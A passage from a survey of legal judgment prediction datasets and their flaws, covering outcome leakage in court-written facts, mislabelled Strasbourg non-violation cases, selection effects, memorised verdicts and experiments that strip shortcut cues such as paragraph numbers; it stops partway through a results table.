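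A newer Strasbourg benchmark, ECtHR-NPD, tests whether models can predict how much compensation the court awards. When the court finds a violation, Article 41 of the Convention allows it to award compensation for non-pecuniary damage, meaning harm such as suffering and humiliation. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) collects 14,575 judgments from 1968 to March 2026 and records the award in each. A model receives the facts, the violated articles, details such as the country and year, and economic data about the country, but not what the applicant asked for or the court's reasoning about compensation.

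Pu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.495 on zero awards for a predictor that always outputs zero, which implies that about 33% of awards are zero. Such a predictor has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of zero awards, p, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p).

Always predicting the median award from the training cases gives an average error of €11,006. The best system, a set of decision trees called CatBoost, reduced this by about 10%, to €9,881. The prompted language models ranged from a small Qwen3.5 to GPT-5.4. Of these, the small Qwen3.5 had the lowest error, about €10,800, and accuracy did not consistently improve with model size.

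No published formula fixes the amount of an award, so it is hard to say how much better a model could do. The court decides on what it calls an equitable basis. The dataset lists the articles the state violated, but these don't determine the award. In the notation of the three tests, L(x, r) has no known value here. If a tester took a case in the dataset where the violation lasted 18 months and doubled the duration, the award should presumably rise, but nobody could say by how much. The tester could at most check whether the model's answer moves in the right direction.

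### Appeals in Switzerland and India

The Swiss dataset of Niklaus and colleagues contains more than 85,000 decisions from 2000 to 2020, about 50,000 in German, 31,000 in French and 4,000 in Italian. *One Law, Many Languages* (2023) notes that each decision comes with its year, area of law and canton (Swiss region) of origin. The area of law is the label closest to the rule, because the articles applied and the grounds of appeal are not labelled. A dismissal could therefore mean that the appellant failed on any of several conditions.

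*ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) describes ILDC as a dataset of about 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India, in which a model predicts from the case description whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. The dataset also includes some sentence-level explanations of the outcome.

The Supreme Court of India hears both criminal and civil appeals, and both are labeled the same way. In a criminal case, "accepted" can mean that the court acquitted someone whom a lower court had convicted or, if the prosecution appealed, that it convicted someone whom a lower court had acquitted. To learn what the law required, a user would first have to find out who appealed and against what. The survey by Hou and colleagues lists NyayaAnumana, a newer collection of Indian case documents, among the texts that developers use to give language models general legal knowledge.

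An appeal court often decides whether the lower court made an error, and gives that court some leeway on the facts. The outcome then depends on both the rules that governed the original dispute and the rules that govern appeals. A model that applied the rules of the original dispute perfectly could still predict the wrong outcome for the appeal.

### Employment claims in the United Kingdom

A single employment dispute often contains several claims with different results. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) splits 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal into 33,158 claims, an average of 2.5 per judgment. The claimant won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%, and the remaining 11.7% ended in some other way, such as an order to submit more evidence. AppealCase, a 2026 dataset of civil appeals, also gives the decision on each claim.

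Splitting the judgments by claim helps with identifying the rule, because unfair dismissal and age discrimination have different legal tests, which a single label for the whole case would have mixed together. But the claim descriptions average only 5.6 tokens (words or pieces of words), for example "discrimination due to age". The facts are a summary written by a language model, averaging about 81 tokens, which is often too short to include every fact that matters. For instance, the right to claim unfair dismissal usually depends on how long the claimant had worked for the employer, and if the summary leaves that out, even a perfect lawyer would have to guess the outcome.

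A language model also labelled the 32,030 training claims, but a human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims, so the scores at least measure agreement with a person's reading of the judgments.

### Class actions and the Supreme Court in the United States

Semo and colleagues used documents that exist before any ruling. Their dataset contains 10,759 complaints filed between 2012 and 2022 in class actions (lawsuits in which one person sues on behalf of many). The plaintiffs won 49.2% of the cases, by the researchers' definition of a win. A complaint usually names the statute the defendant allegedly violated, so a user can often find the rule, though only as the plaintiff's lawyer saw it.

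The outcomes are a bigger problem for studying rules. Settlements, which count as wins, make up 48.6% of the cases, and unopposed dismissals, which count as losses, make up another 42.2%. The label therefore does not come from a contested ruling in about 91% of the cases. A company may settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more, and a plaintiff may drop a strong one for lack of money. Only 7.0% of the cases ended because the court granted the defendant's motion to dismiss. These cases do involve a legal standard, because a complaint must contain enough facts for a claim that is "plausible on its face" to survive such a motion.

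The best model in 2022 got 66.8% of its predictions right. That figure is also dated, and a higher one today would still mostly reflect how well a model guesses what the parties will do.

Experts hand-coded each case in the Supreme Court Database, which Katz and colleagues used for their predictions, for features including the decision, its political direction and the issue. *LexGLUE* uses the cases from 1946 onwards, which are coded by 278 issues in 14 areas, such as criminal procedure and civil rights. Its task is to identify the area from the court's opinion, so a high score does not show that a model can predict judgments.

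The issue code shows what a case was about but not what the law required, which was often unsettled when the case began. The Supreme Court generally takes controversial or complex cases that the lower courts have not resolved well, and its decision may change the rule. When it does, the label follows from a rule that did not exist when the parties acted.

### The datasets compared

The last two columns of the table show how much a user could learn about the law from each dataset without reading the original judgments.

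| Dataset | Cases and period | Input | Label and balance | Is the rule recorded? | Are the elements recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | 2,676,075 Chinese criminal cases, published by 2018 | Facts from the judgment | Article, charge, prison term; all convictions; ten charges cover 79.0% | Article number | No |
| LJPIV | 2,260 Chinese criminal cases | Facts, half of them rewritten by a language model | Charge or "innocent"; half innocent | Charge | Partly: stage of the analysis, by sentence |
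| JurisMM | 101,544 Chinese criminal cases, 2014 to early 2024 | Case text | Article, charge, prison term; categories evened out | Article number, with the text in a library | No |
| AR-Bench | 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments | Judgments, some with introduced errors | Presence, type and correction of an error; uneven | Article number and text | Partly: sentencing factors |
| Aletras and colleagues | 584 Strasbourg cases, published by 2016 | Judgment without the result | Violation or not; 50% each | Article | No |
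| Chalkidis and colleagues, 2019 | 11,478 Strasbourg cases, 1959–2018 | Facts | Articles violated; 50% violations in training, 66% in testing | Only if violated | No |
| LexGLUE, Strasbourg tasks | About 11,000 cases, 2001–2019 | Facts | Articles violated (A) or allegedly violated (B) | Article | No |
| ECtHR-NPD | 14,575 Strasbourg cases, 1968–2026 | Facts, violated articles, case and economic data | Award in euros; about a third zero in testing | Violated articles, but no formula for the award | Partly: features such as duration |
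| Swiss-Judgment-Prediction | Over 85,000 appeals, 2000–2020 | Facts | Approval or dismissal; 80% dismissals in the German test set | Area of law | No |
| ILDC | About 35,000 Indian Supreme Court cases | Case description | Accepted or rejected | No | Some explanations |
| UK Employment Tribunal | 33,158 claims in 13,253 judgments | Summaries written by a language model | Win 39.5%, loss 48.8%, other 11.7% | Type of claim | No |
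| US class actions | 10,759 complaints, 2012–2022 | Plaintiff's allegations and facts | Win 49.2%, lose 50.8% | Only as alleged | No |
| US Supreme Court Database | All cases, 1946–2020, in the version used for LexGLUE | Features coded by experts | Decision and its direction | Issue | No |

AR-Bench includes a comparison of datasets that lists CAIL2018 as having no law articles. CAIL2018 does lack the text of the articles, but it includes their numbers, which Xiao and colleagues extracted from every judgment.

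### Criminal and civil data

The rule a court applied is easier to identify in criminal data than in civil data. A court that convicts someone has to name the crime, and Chinese judgments cite the article, so a simple script can extract it. A civil judgment may deal with several claims under different rules, and most researchers reduce it to who won. That is partly their choice, because a civil dataset can include the rules. Semo and colleagues mention a dataset of 100,000 Chinese divorce cases in which the model receives the applicable articles along with the facts and the plaintiff's requests.

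Civil data are better for studying failed claims. Nearly half of the UK employment claims failed, while CAIL2018 has no acquittals. But the label "loss" doesn't give the reason. In an unfair dismissal case, the claimant may not have been an employee, may not have worked there long enough, may have resigned voluntarily, or may have been dismissed for a fair reason. A tester who wants to turn that loss into a win needs to know which reason applies.

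In the criminal data, we usually know the rule but rarely see a defendant who fails to meet one of its conditions. The civil data contain many such failures, but we usually don't know which condition was missing. A dataset of Japanese tort cases (claims for wrongful harm) is closer to what a tester needs because it includes rationales as well as outcomes.

A tester can partly avoid the problem by using charges that differ in one element. Murder and intentional injury both involve a deliberate attack, but murder requires an intention to kill. If the court convicted a defendant of intentional injury after a stabbing, that intention may have been missing. The tester could add facts that clearly show it, such as a written plan to kill the victim, and check whether the model changes the charge. This works only for elements that separate one crime from another, so it would leave age, sanity and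 self-defence untested.

### Codes and precedents

Legal systems also differ in where their rules are found. Lawyers distinguish between civil law countries, such as China and Switzerland, and common law countries, such as the United States and India. "Civil law" here means a system based on written codes, not the law of non-criminal cases. Semo and colleagues explain that courts in both systems use statutes and precedents, but that statutes matter more in civil law countries and precedents matter more in common law countries.

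Where the law is codified, an article number can be enough to find the rule. Article 234 of China's Criminal Law provides for up to three years in prison for intentionally injuring someone, and more if the injury is serious. Hu's 12-month sentence is within the limit for an ordinary injury. But the article doesn't always contain the whole rule. Kang and colleagues added the Supreme People's Court's interpretations to their library of 438 articles because the interpretations can settle what a general phrase in the code means.

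A rule that comes from precedent may be spread over earlier judgments that the dataset does not identify. As Hart observed, there is no single correct way to state the rule behind a line of cases, so two competent users could read the same precedents and disagree about which altered facts should change the outcome.

The type of legal system is a poor guide to whether a dataset identifies the written rule, though. Switzerland has codes, but its dataset does not show which article the court applied. The UK relies heavily on precedent, but unfair dismissal and discrimination claims arise under statutes, so the type of claim points to a written rule. The Strasbourg court's datasets identify the article, but Article 3 only prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. Whether three days in an overcrowded cell count as degrading depends on the court's earlier decisions, which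 the label "Article 3" does not include.

The best starting points for altering cases are rules with plain conditions, such as the 10 cubic metres of timber or a fine of one to five times the money involved. LJPIV and AR-Bench both contain such rules, and a user can check the right answer against the law. But in the cases where we know exactly which condition failed, a language model or a researcher made it fail, and no court ruled on those facts.

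## Audits of the case texts and the outcome labels

Datasets of real court cases also have problems. Several groups of researchers checked the source documents and found that courts had written some of the facts to fit the decision, and that some labels recorded something other than what their names suggest.

### How a court writes the facts

The statement of facts in a judgment covers only what bears on the rules the court has chosen to apply, and it also reflects whom the court believed. Medvedeva and McBride point out that witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing, and that the court has to choose between the two sides' accounts when they conflict. They quote Tippett and colleagues, who studied legal briefs, as saying that statements of facts in judgments are "tailored for consistency with the decision".

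Judges can describe the facts in a way that reflects their decision without being dishonest. Suppose an employee says that her manager dismissed her for reporting a safety problem, and the manager says that she kept arriving late. A tribunal that believes the manager has good reason to list the dates she was late, but little reason to describe the safety problem in detail. A model can infer from that list whom the tribunal believed, which the lawyers preparing for the hearing could not have known. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the input contains information that exists only because the court had already decided.

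Leakage from the judgment into the case text ruins a forecast, but it does less harm to a test of rule-following. A tribunal has to decide whether an employee was late before it can apply the law on dismissal, so a tester may reasonably give the model the tribunal's findings. But if the tribunal left out facts that weigh against its decision, the model doesn't have to identify which facts matter. And if the tribunal wrote that the claimant "failed to establish" her case, the model can predict the outcome without applying the rule.

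Watson and colleagues checked how often their summaries of UK employment cases reveal the outcome. The language model that wrote the summaries was told to leave the outcome out, but at least one of two legal experts marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%) as revealing it. This count covers only hints that a reader would notice. A model might also learn from patterns that no annotator would mark, for example, if tribunals write longer accounts when the claimant wins.

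### Three tasks under one name

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) divides what researchers had called prediction into three tasks that differ in the text given to the model.

| Task | What the model reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome identification | The judgment, including the verdict | Finding the words "dismisses the appeal" in a ruling |
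| Outcome-based categorisation | The judgment without the verdict or any reference to it | Choosing Hu's charge from the court's statement of facts |
| Outcome forecasting | Only what existed before the ruling | Guessing from a complaint how a class action will end |

Identifying a verdict stated in the text is useful for labelling cases, and Xiao and colleagues used a script to do this for CAIL2018. But researchers who mean to test prediction can end up testing identification if they don't remove every reference to the verdict from the input. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues, 2021) reports that this happened in the study by Aletras and colleagues, where some of the court's arguments that mentioned the outcome stayed in the input. A later study that corrected the problem averaged 75% accuracy over nine articles of the Convention,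 compared with the original 79% over three.

Ovcharov checks for this mistake with a simple program that uses no model and searches the first 1,500 characters of each document for the name of one of the possible answers. On Dutch documents, where the task is to say whether the text is a judgment or an advisory opinion, the program was right 96% of the time, while a constant answer would have been right 50% of the time. For French case outcomes, Ovcharov removed the ruling and kept only the facts, and the program did no better than a constant answer, which would have been right 32% of the time. The best of nine language models, Claude Sonnet 5, reached 44.2%. That is low for a 2026 model, but the task was hardly fair, because about 93% of the decisions came from the Cour de cassation. That court reviews how lower courts applied the law, so the facts alone omit much of what it had to decide.

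Medvedeva and McBride surveyed 171 English-language papers, published from 2014 to August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. Using each paper's description of its data, they checked whether the model's input had existed before the ruling. Only 12 papers (7%) met this condition, and only 7 of those used text. Three others used private data that outsiders could not check. The 12 papers reported accuracies between 56% and 79%, while others in the survey reported as much as 98% for the Strasbourg court and 99% for French courts.

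These ranges come from different courts and tasks, so the difference between them does not measure leakage. The survey predates most work with large language models, and the 7% may have changed since. However, ECtHR-NPD, the 2026 dataset on compensation, still uses judgments. Medvedeva and McBride were asking whether a system could help someone whose case is still open, a question that matters less for a test of rule-following.

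### The same cases before and after the ruling

The Strasbourg court publishes accounts of a case both before and after deciding it, which allows a direct comparison. When it asks a government to respond to an application, it publishes a notice that summarises the events as the applicant described them and lists the court's questions to the government. The ruling often follows years later. Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues trained and tested models on the same cases twice, once with the notices and once with the facts from the final decisions. The table shows the macro-F1 of their hierarchical BERT, which they trained each time on rulings from earlier years.

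| Year of ruling | Test cases | Facts from the final decision | Notice published beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 447 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 503 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 519 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 540 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 509 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Medvedeva and McBride cite the 2019 scores, 0.92 on final facts and 0.64 on notices, which are the furthest apart of the five years. The gap was more typically 16 to 18 points, as in the previous three years. In 2020 the score was higher on the notices, because the score on final facts fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues checked whether the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the countries involved or the court's policies had changed, but found nothing that explained the drop.

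The 2020 result suggests that the model had not learned human rights law. Based on the reported precision and recall, it classified about 366 of the 509 cases as non-violations, when only 167 were. The Convention did not change between 2019 and 2020, so a model applying it should not have lost 36 points in a year. A model that relied on some feature of the court's write-ups could lose that much if the feature changed.

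The hierarchical BERT read only the first eight paragraphs of facts, and LEGAL-BERT read only the first 512 word pieces. Medvedeva and colleagues note that the opening facts are generally about the procedure and the applicant, while the events behind the complaint tend to come later. LEGAL-BERT still scored 0.90 on the final facts in 2019.

Missing information could also help explain the gap. A notice contains only one side's story, while the final facts also reflect the government's. Watson and colleagues point out that a score on pre-decision text (documents written before the ruling) may fall both because the leakage is gone and because relevant information is missing. With the notices, the hierarchical BERT did better on violations (an F1 of 0.67 in 2019) than on non-violations (0.61), as we would expect if it had not seen the government's defence.

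Medvedeva and colleagues ruled out one simple version of this explanation, that the final facts help because they are longer. They cut the middle out of the final facts to make them about as long as the notices. A word-count classifier scored 0.83 for 2019 and 0.77 for 2018 on the shortened text, compared with 0.79 and 0.78 on the full text. However, the shortened facts could still contain material from both sides.

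A lower court's judgment might help separate the explanations, because it covers both sides and is written before the appeal. Waltl and colleagues predicted the outcomes of German tax appeals from such judgments, with an average F1 of only 0.57. This suggests that a two-sided text is not enough, but appeals may simply be harder to predict. A better experiment would give a Strasbourg model the notice and the government's written reply. A score near 0.83 would mean that the notices had lacked information, while one that stayed near 0.65 would suggest leakage.

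Until someone runs it, neither 0.64 nor 0.92 is much evidence about whether the model follows rules. A model that can apply the law could still score 0.64, because even a lawyer who knew the Convention perfectly would get some cases wrong after hearing only the applicant.

### What "non-violation" meant

The labels have had less scrutiny than the texts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) checked the cases labelled "non-violation" in the 2019 Strasbourg dataset of Chalkidis and colleagues. The "Anything else" row in the table shows the totals minus the paper's counts.

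| What the court had decided | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 652 | 382 |
| Application wholly inadmissible | 2,612 | 631 |
| Application partly inadmissible | 24 | 5 |
| Anything else | 261 | 6 |
| All cases labelled "non-violation" | 3,549 | 1,024 |

Only 18% of the training labels were right by this count. The "anything else" row probably includes a second error that Namazov and colleagues describe, in which the court found a violation but its conclusion lacked the keywords used for labelling.

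The court rejects an application as inadmissible if, for example, the applicant has not first tried the courts in their own country or applies too late. If a prisoner beaten by guards misses the deadline, the court rejects the application without considering whether the beating breached Article 3. A model that predicts "violation" from the description of the beating may be right about Article 3, but its answer counts as wrong because the label reflects the decision on admissibility. The facts behind that decision, such as the date of the application, may be missing from the input.

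With these labels, a model could score well without recognising complaints that fail on their merits. In 382 of the roughly 3,000 test cases, the court examined the complaint and found no violation. A model that answered "violation" in all 382 and matched the label in every other case would have an F1 of about 91 for violations and 77 for non-violations, a macro-F1 of about 84. The best model of 2019 scored 82.0. It surely made other mistakes, but its score is compatible with having learned almost nothing about why complaints fail.

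The court declares some applications inadmissible for procedural reasons, such as late filing, and others because it considers them plainly unfounded in substance. Medvedeva and colleagues counted the unfounded ones as non-violations because they regard them as clearer examples of non-violation. Namazov and colleagues leave out all inadmissible cases because they hold that the court never assessed the merits. If Medvedeva and colleagues are right, some of the 2,612 labels are correct and the audit overstates the error.

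Counting inadmissible cases as non-violations may also have affected the comparison of notices with final facts. The final document in an inadmissible case is a decision, while in the other cases it is a judgment. If the court drafts the two differently, a model could identify many non-violations by document type alone. It couldn't do this with the notices, because the court writes them before it knows how the application will end.

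The problem is much smaller in the 2021 dataset by Chalkidis and colleagues, where 726 of the 762 training cases labelled "non-violation" were labelled correctly. Namazov and colleagues also built a new dataset, with 15,221 violations and 1,573 non-violations. On a balanced sample from it, LEGAL-BERT reached an F1 of 0.77. Lawyers then assessed the passages behind the model's answers and mostly rated them poorly.

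### Complaints that the court rejects

Even when correct, the labels in the usual Strasbourg task list only the articles that the state violated. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) point out in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* that an article may be missing either because the court rejected the complaint under it or because the applicant never made one. They separated the two cases and asked models to predict the rejected complaints as well as the successful ones.

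The paper's abstract reports an F1 of 75.06 on successful complaints and 10.09 on rejected ones, where random guessing scores 11.12. The two scores come from different versions of one simple design. The BERT version scored 75.06 on successful complaints and 6.62 on rejected ones, while the LEGAL-BERT version scored 74.85 and 10.09.

The models did worse on rejected complaints even where these outnumbered successful ones, so a shortage of examples does not seem to explain the gap. The data contained 796 rejected and 654 successful complaints for Article 8 (private and family life), and 1,197 and 1,031 for Article 13 (the right to an effective remedy). Under Article 13, the simple design did not correctly identify any of the rejected complaints. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that successful complaints resemble earlier successes, while a complaint usually fails because some particular fact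 sets it apart from them.

One example is Wetjen, a German case in which the authorities took children away from religious parents who caned them. The court found no violation of Article 8. It did find a violation in a Swiss case in the training data, about a mother who resisted sending her child to a father in an ultra-orthodox religious movement, amid allegations of domestic violence. Both cases involve religion, abuse and a state that intervenes in a family. The best simple models got Wetjen wrong, although a lawyer can see that the state was protecting the children from the parents who brought the complaint.

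Valvoda and colleagues improved the score with a model that makes two predictions, whether the applicant invoked the article and whether the court would then uphold the complaint. It combines them as follows:

P(rejected) = P(invoked) × (1 − P(upheld if invoked))

If the model assigns a 90% probability to the applicant having invoked Article 8 and a 30% probability to such a complaint succeeding, the probability of a rejection is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. This raised the F1 on rejected complaints to 24.01, and the model predicted the outcome of Wetjen correctly. Its designers say it learned nothing about the law itself. It used the topic of a case, which usually reveals which articles the applicant invoked.

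These scores are low partly because the model has to predict which articles the applicant invoked before it can predict which complaints failed, which a judge never has to do. The labels are also imperfect. Valvoda and colleagues counted an invoked article as a rejection whenever the court did not find it violated. But the court sometimes finds one violation and then declares it "not necessary to examine" another complaint. The second complaint is then labeled a rejection, although nothing in the facts would show that it had failed.

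Still, rejected complaints deserve more attention than they get. Complaints that look like violations but lack one element can reveal that a model ignores that element, as the low-income newcomers do in the housing example. A score for violated articles hardly depends on whether the model can explain why such complaints were rejected.

### Cases that never reach the dataset

Many disputes leave no judgment for researchers to collect because the parties settle or the loser decides not to appeal. Medvedeva and McBride note that many courts also publish only some of their decisions. The Strasbourg court sends a notice to the government for only about 15 to 20% of applications and skips those that raise repetitive issues. Namazov and colleagues downloaded about 390,000 cases and had 89,000 left after removing those with corrupted records or in languages other than English.

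The share of wins in a dataset can be far from an applicant's real chances. The European Court of Human Rights rejects around 90% of applications as inadmissible, yet it found a violation in 91% of the cases in the dataset that Namazov and colleagues built from rulings on the merits.

Selection can create a shortcut even when the court follows the rule perfectly. Suppose 100 employees sue small firms and 100 sue large ones, and half of the claims in each group are legally sound. Large firms fight every claim. Small firms can't afford to lose at trial, so they settle 40 of the 50 sound claims and fight the other 60 claims. The tribunal then upholds every sound claim it hears and rejects every unsound one.

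| Employer | Claims | Sound claims settled | Claims tried | Claimant wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 (17%) |
| Large firm | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The size of the firm is irrelevant to the rule and the tribunal ignored it, but it predicts the outcome. A model trained on the tried cases could learn to predict that small firms win, even if every label were correct and every statement of facts neutral. This would raise its score on a test set from the same tribunal. Adding the settlements as wins for the claimants, as Semo and colleagues did for US class actions, would correct the imbalance in this example because only sound claims settle, but in real disputes some weak claims settle too.

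### Judgments that the model has already read

Courts publish their judgments online, and developers train large language models on text from the web. A model's training data may therefore include the ruling that a tester asks it to predict, or a newspaper article about it. The model could then reproduce the verdict from memory without applying the legal rules.

One way to check whether a model has memorised cases is to compare its performance on cases from before and after its training data ends. *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) describes such a comparison for computer programming. The original GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved most problems that a competition website had published before that date and failed on the later ones, which suggests that it had at least partly memorised the solutions.

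In 2026, Ovcharov applied the method to 4,908 court decisions from 2023 or earlier and 1,099 from 2025 onwards. All nine models were 0.3 to 3.0 points less accurate on the recent decisions. If memorisation explained the drop, the models whose training data ends before 2025 should have lost the most. But Llama 3.3, whose data ends in December 2023, lost 2.4 points, and Llama 4 Maverick, whose data ends in August 2024, lost 2.1, while Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models, lost 3.0. The results therefore show no sign of memorisation, but they are weak evidence about verdicts because most of the tasks asked for the type of court or document, which a model can often find in the text.

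Testers can also disguise the cases. In Arvin's *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025), a language model replaces the case names and citations in passages from US opinions with invented ones, and a second model must identify the legal holding each passage refers to. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) repeats the test with newer models. GPT-6 Luna scored 73.8 on the original passages and 73.3 on the disguised ones. Given only the citation, it scored 41.7, about twice what guessing among five options would give. It evidently had some information about the cited cases but hardly needed it when given the passage. This test also concerns holdings rather than verdicts, and a model can still recognise a famous case by its facts after the names are changed.

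There is less evidence about verdicts, and it is less reassuring. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that in early experiments models had memorised Strasbourg cases, especially widely discussed ones. The study switched to 30 recent cases on freedom of expression, but some of these were decided before its model's training data ended on 31 August 2025.

Telling a model to disregard what it remembers does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this on questions about world events, such as whether Israel and Lebanon would agree to a ceasefire by a certain date. The models' reasoning looked similar whether or not the event fell within their training data, but their answers were better when it did. The paper recommends using only events that happened after every tested model's training data ends.

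Medvedeva and McBride suggest a stricter version for courts, in which researchers collect documents from pending cases, record the model's answers and wait for the rulings. This would rule out leakage and memorised verdicts, though the documents could still be one-sided. In Strasbourg the wait may last years, by which time the model would be obsolete. An employment tribunal might be quicker, but researchers in the UK mostly cannot get the claim and response forms.

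## Experiments that remove cues, and comparisons with lawyers' reasons

Researchers who have only published judgments can still look for shortcuts by deleting a suspected cue and measuring how much the score changes. If they delete it from the test cases only, the change shows whether the trained model was using it. If they also delete it from the training cases, the new score shows whether a model can do as well without it. Neither figure shows whether the model uses the legally relevant facts, so some researchers have also compared the passages that influence a model with those that lawyers consider important.

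### Paragraph numbers in Strasbourg judgments

Most of the "non-violation" cases in the 2019 Strasbourg dataset were inadmissible applications. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* describes how the court writes these up differently from admissible cases. The facts of an inadmissible case almost always begin with a set sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, such as "Mr Hansen is a Danish national, represented by Ms Holm, a lawyer practising in Aarhus". In an admissible case, the court puts this information in an earlier section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out. The court numbers its paragraphs continuously, so the facts of an admissible case also start at a higher paragraph number.

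| Training cases | Violation | "Non-violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Cases containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |

The researchers trained a hierarchical model on these cases, using LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text. It achieved a macro-F1 of 81.23 at predicting whether the court had found any violation. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the same model scored 51.16. The court found a violation in about two-thirds of the test cases, so tossing a coin would score about 49. A second model, which they trained on cases without the numbers, scored 82.67.

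The fall to 51.16 is strong evidence that the first model relied on the numbers. Part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar format, since the model had never seen a case without numbers. But a lawyer would hardly need them, and a model that followed the Convention should not have lost 30 points.

The 82.67 doesn't show that the second model learned some law once the shortcut was gone, because its training cases still contained the word "represented" and still differed in length. The researchers report that inserting "represented" into the facts of a violation case flipped their trained models' predictions, although they don't say how often. They also trained very small decision trees on single words, deleted the words that each tree had used, and trained again. The first trees scored close to the BERT models, and the scores fell steeply only after the fifth round of deletions. The text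 evidently contained many cues that could replace one another.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

The researchers could not delete a case's length, and many details besides the country's name reveal which country is involved. They therefore used adversarial training, which discourages a model from encoding a feature that remains in the text.

An expert on the Strasbourg court sorted the words that the decision trees had used into legally relevant and irrelevant ones, so that the researchers could suppress the irrelevant ones. For the task of predicting whether there was any violation, the irrelevant words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most of these could appear in the sentence about Mr Hansen. The researchers added the country and the length of the facts to the list of features to suppress.

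The model itself has two parts. A feature extractor, F, turns the text of a case, x, into a list of numbers, and a classifier, C, predicts the outcome, y, from those numbers. For each unwanted feature k, the researchers added another small network, a discriminator D_k, which tries to work out the feature's value, y_k, from the same numbers. For example, one discriminator tries to tell which country the case is against. Each network has a loss, L, which is larger the worse its prediction is. Training pursues two goals at once:

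- Each discriminator minimises L(D_k(F(x)), y_k).
- The extractor and the classifier minimise L(C(F(x)), y) − Σ λ_k L(D_k(F(x)), y_k).

The minus sign means that the extractor's objective falls when a discriminator's loss rises. Suppose there is one discriminator with weight λ = 0.5, the classifier's loss is 0.40 and the discriminator's loss is 0.20. The extractor's objective is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. If the extractor stops recording the country, the classifier's loss might rise to 0.45 and the discriminator's to 0.60. The objective would fall to 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.15, so training favours the change even though the outcome predictions get slightly worse.

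The researchers trained all the parts together by placing a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and each discriminator. Networks learn by passing corrections backwards from the prediction to the earlier layers. The reversal layer passes the extractor's output forward unchanged but flips the sign of the corrections on the way back. The corrections that help the discriminator identify the country therefore train the extractor to make the country harder to identify from its output.

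To test whether this made the models rely more on the same text as lawyers, the researchers used passages that an expert had marked in 50 cases for the 2021 dataset of Chalkidis and colleagues. They estimated each word's influence with integrated gradients, a method that moves step by step from a blank input to the real text and adds up how strongly each word affects the prediction. They combined these values into a score for each paragraph. If the expert had marked eight paragraphs in a case, for example, they took the model's eight highest-scoring paragraphs and calculated the share that the expert had also marked. The last two columns below are for predicting which articles the state violated.

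| Model | Macro-F1, any violation | Macro-F1, articles violated | Agreement with the expert, articles violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | | | 36.65 |
| Baseline | 81.23 | 58.80 | 40.10 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 82.67 | 58.35 | 41.93 |
| Also suppressing country | 81.22 | 56.40 | 43.56 |
| Also suppressing length | 81.99 | 58.88 | 43.12 |
| Also suppressing listed words | 82.00 | 58.47 | 44.48 |
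| Suppressing all three | 81.53 | 58.06 | 45.95 |

The baseline did only 3.5 points better than random choice, with a standard error of about 3 points. Suppressing all three features raised the margin to 9.3 points. A paired test against the model that had lost only its paragraph numbers gave a p-value of 0.008, so the improvement is probably real. Still, more than half of the model's top paragraphs were ones the expert had not marked. Agreement with the expert rose while macro-F1 for predicting violated articles fell slightly, so the model closest to the expert did not have the highest macro-F1.

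On the simpler task of predicting any violation, the baseline agreed with an expert's passages 29.73% of the time, compared with 28.22% for random choice. A model can therefore score above 80 on this dataset while giving hardly any extra weight to the paragraphs that a lawyer finds important. Suppressing all the cues raised agreement to 34.48%. But the expert who marked these passages had also chosen which words to suppress, so the improvement may partly reflect that person's own view of the cases.

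For the task in the last column, the expert had marked paragraphs that clearly indicated an alleged violation, and the researchers assumed that these would also be relevant to whether the court found one. But different paragraphs can matter for each. For example, a prisoner's account of a beating explains why he complained under Article 3, but the outcome may depend on a later paragraph about the medical evidence.

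The list of suppressed words is also open to dispute. The expert counted a word as relevant only if, on its own, it could enter into legal reasoning. The words judged irrelevant for predicting violated articles therefore included "arrested", "detained" and "hearing". Yet Article 5 protects people against unlawful detention, so whether the state detained the applicant is one of the first things a lawyer would check. Penalising a model for recording the word "detained" may make the rule harder to apply. A failed discriminator also does not prove that the information is gone, since a larger network might still find it.

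### Two hundred phrases from the Employment Tribunal

Watson and colleagues ran similar experiments on their dataset of UK employment claims, where the suspected cues are phrases that give away the outcome. Their best model predicts a win, a loss or some other result by weighing the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases in the case summaries and claim descriptions. They asked DeepSeek, a language model, which of these phrases plausibly revealed the tribunal's decision, and it flagged 200. They compared four versions of the model.

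| Phrases used in training | Phrases used in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
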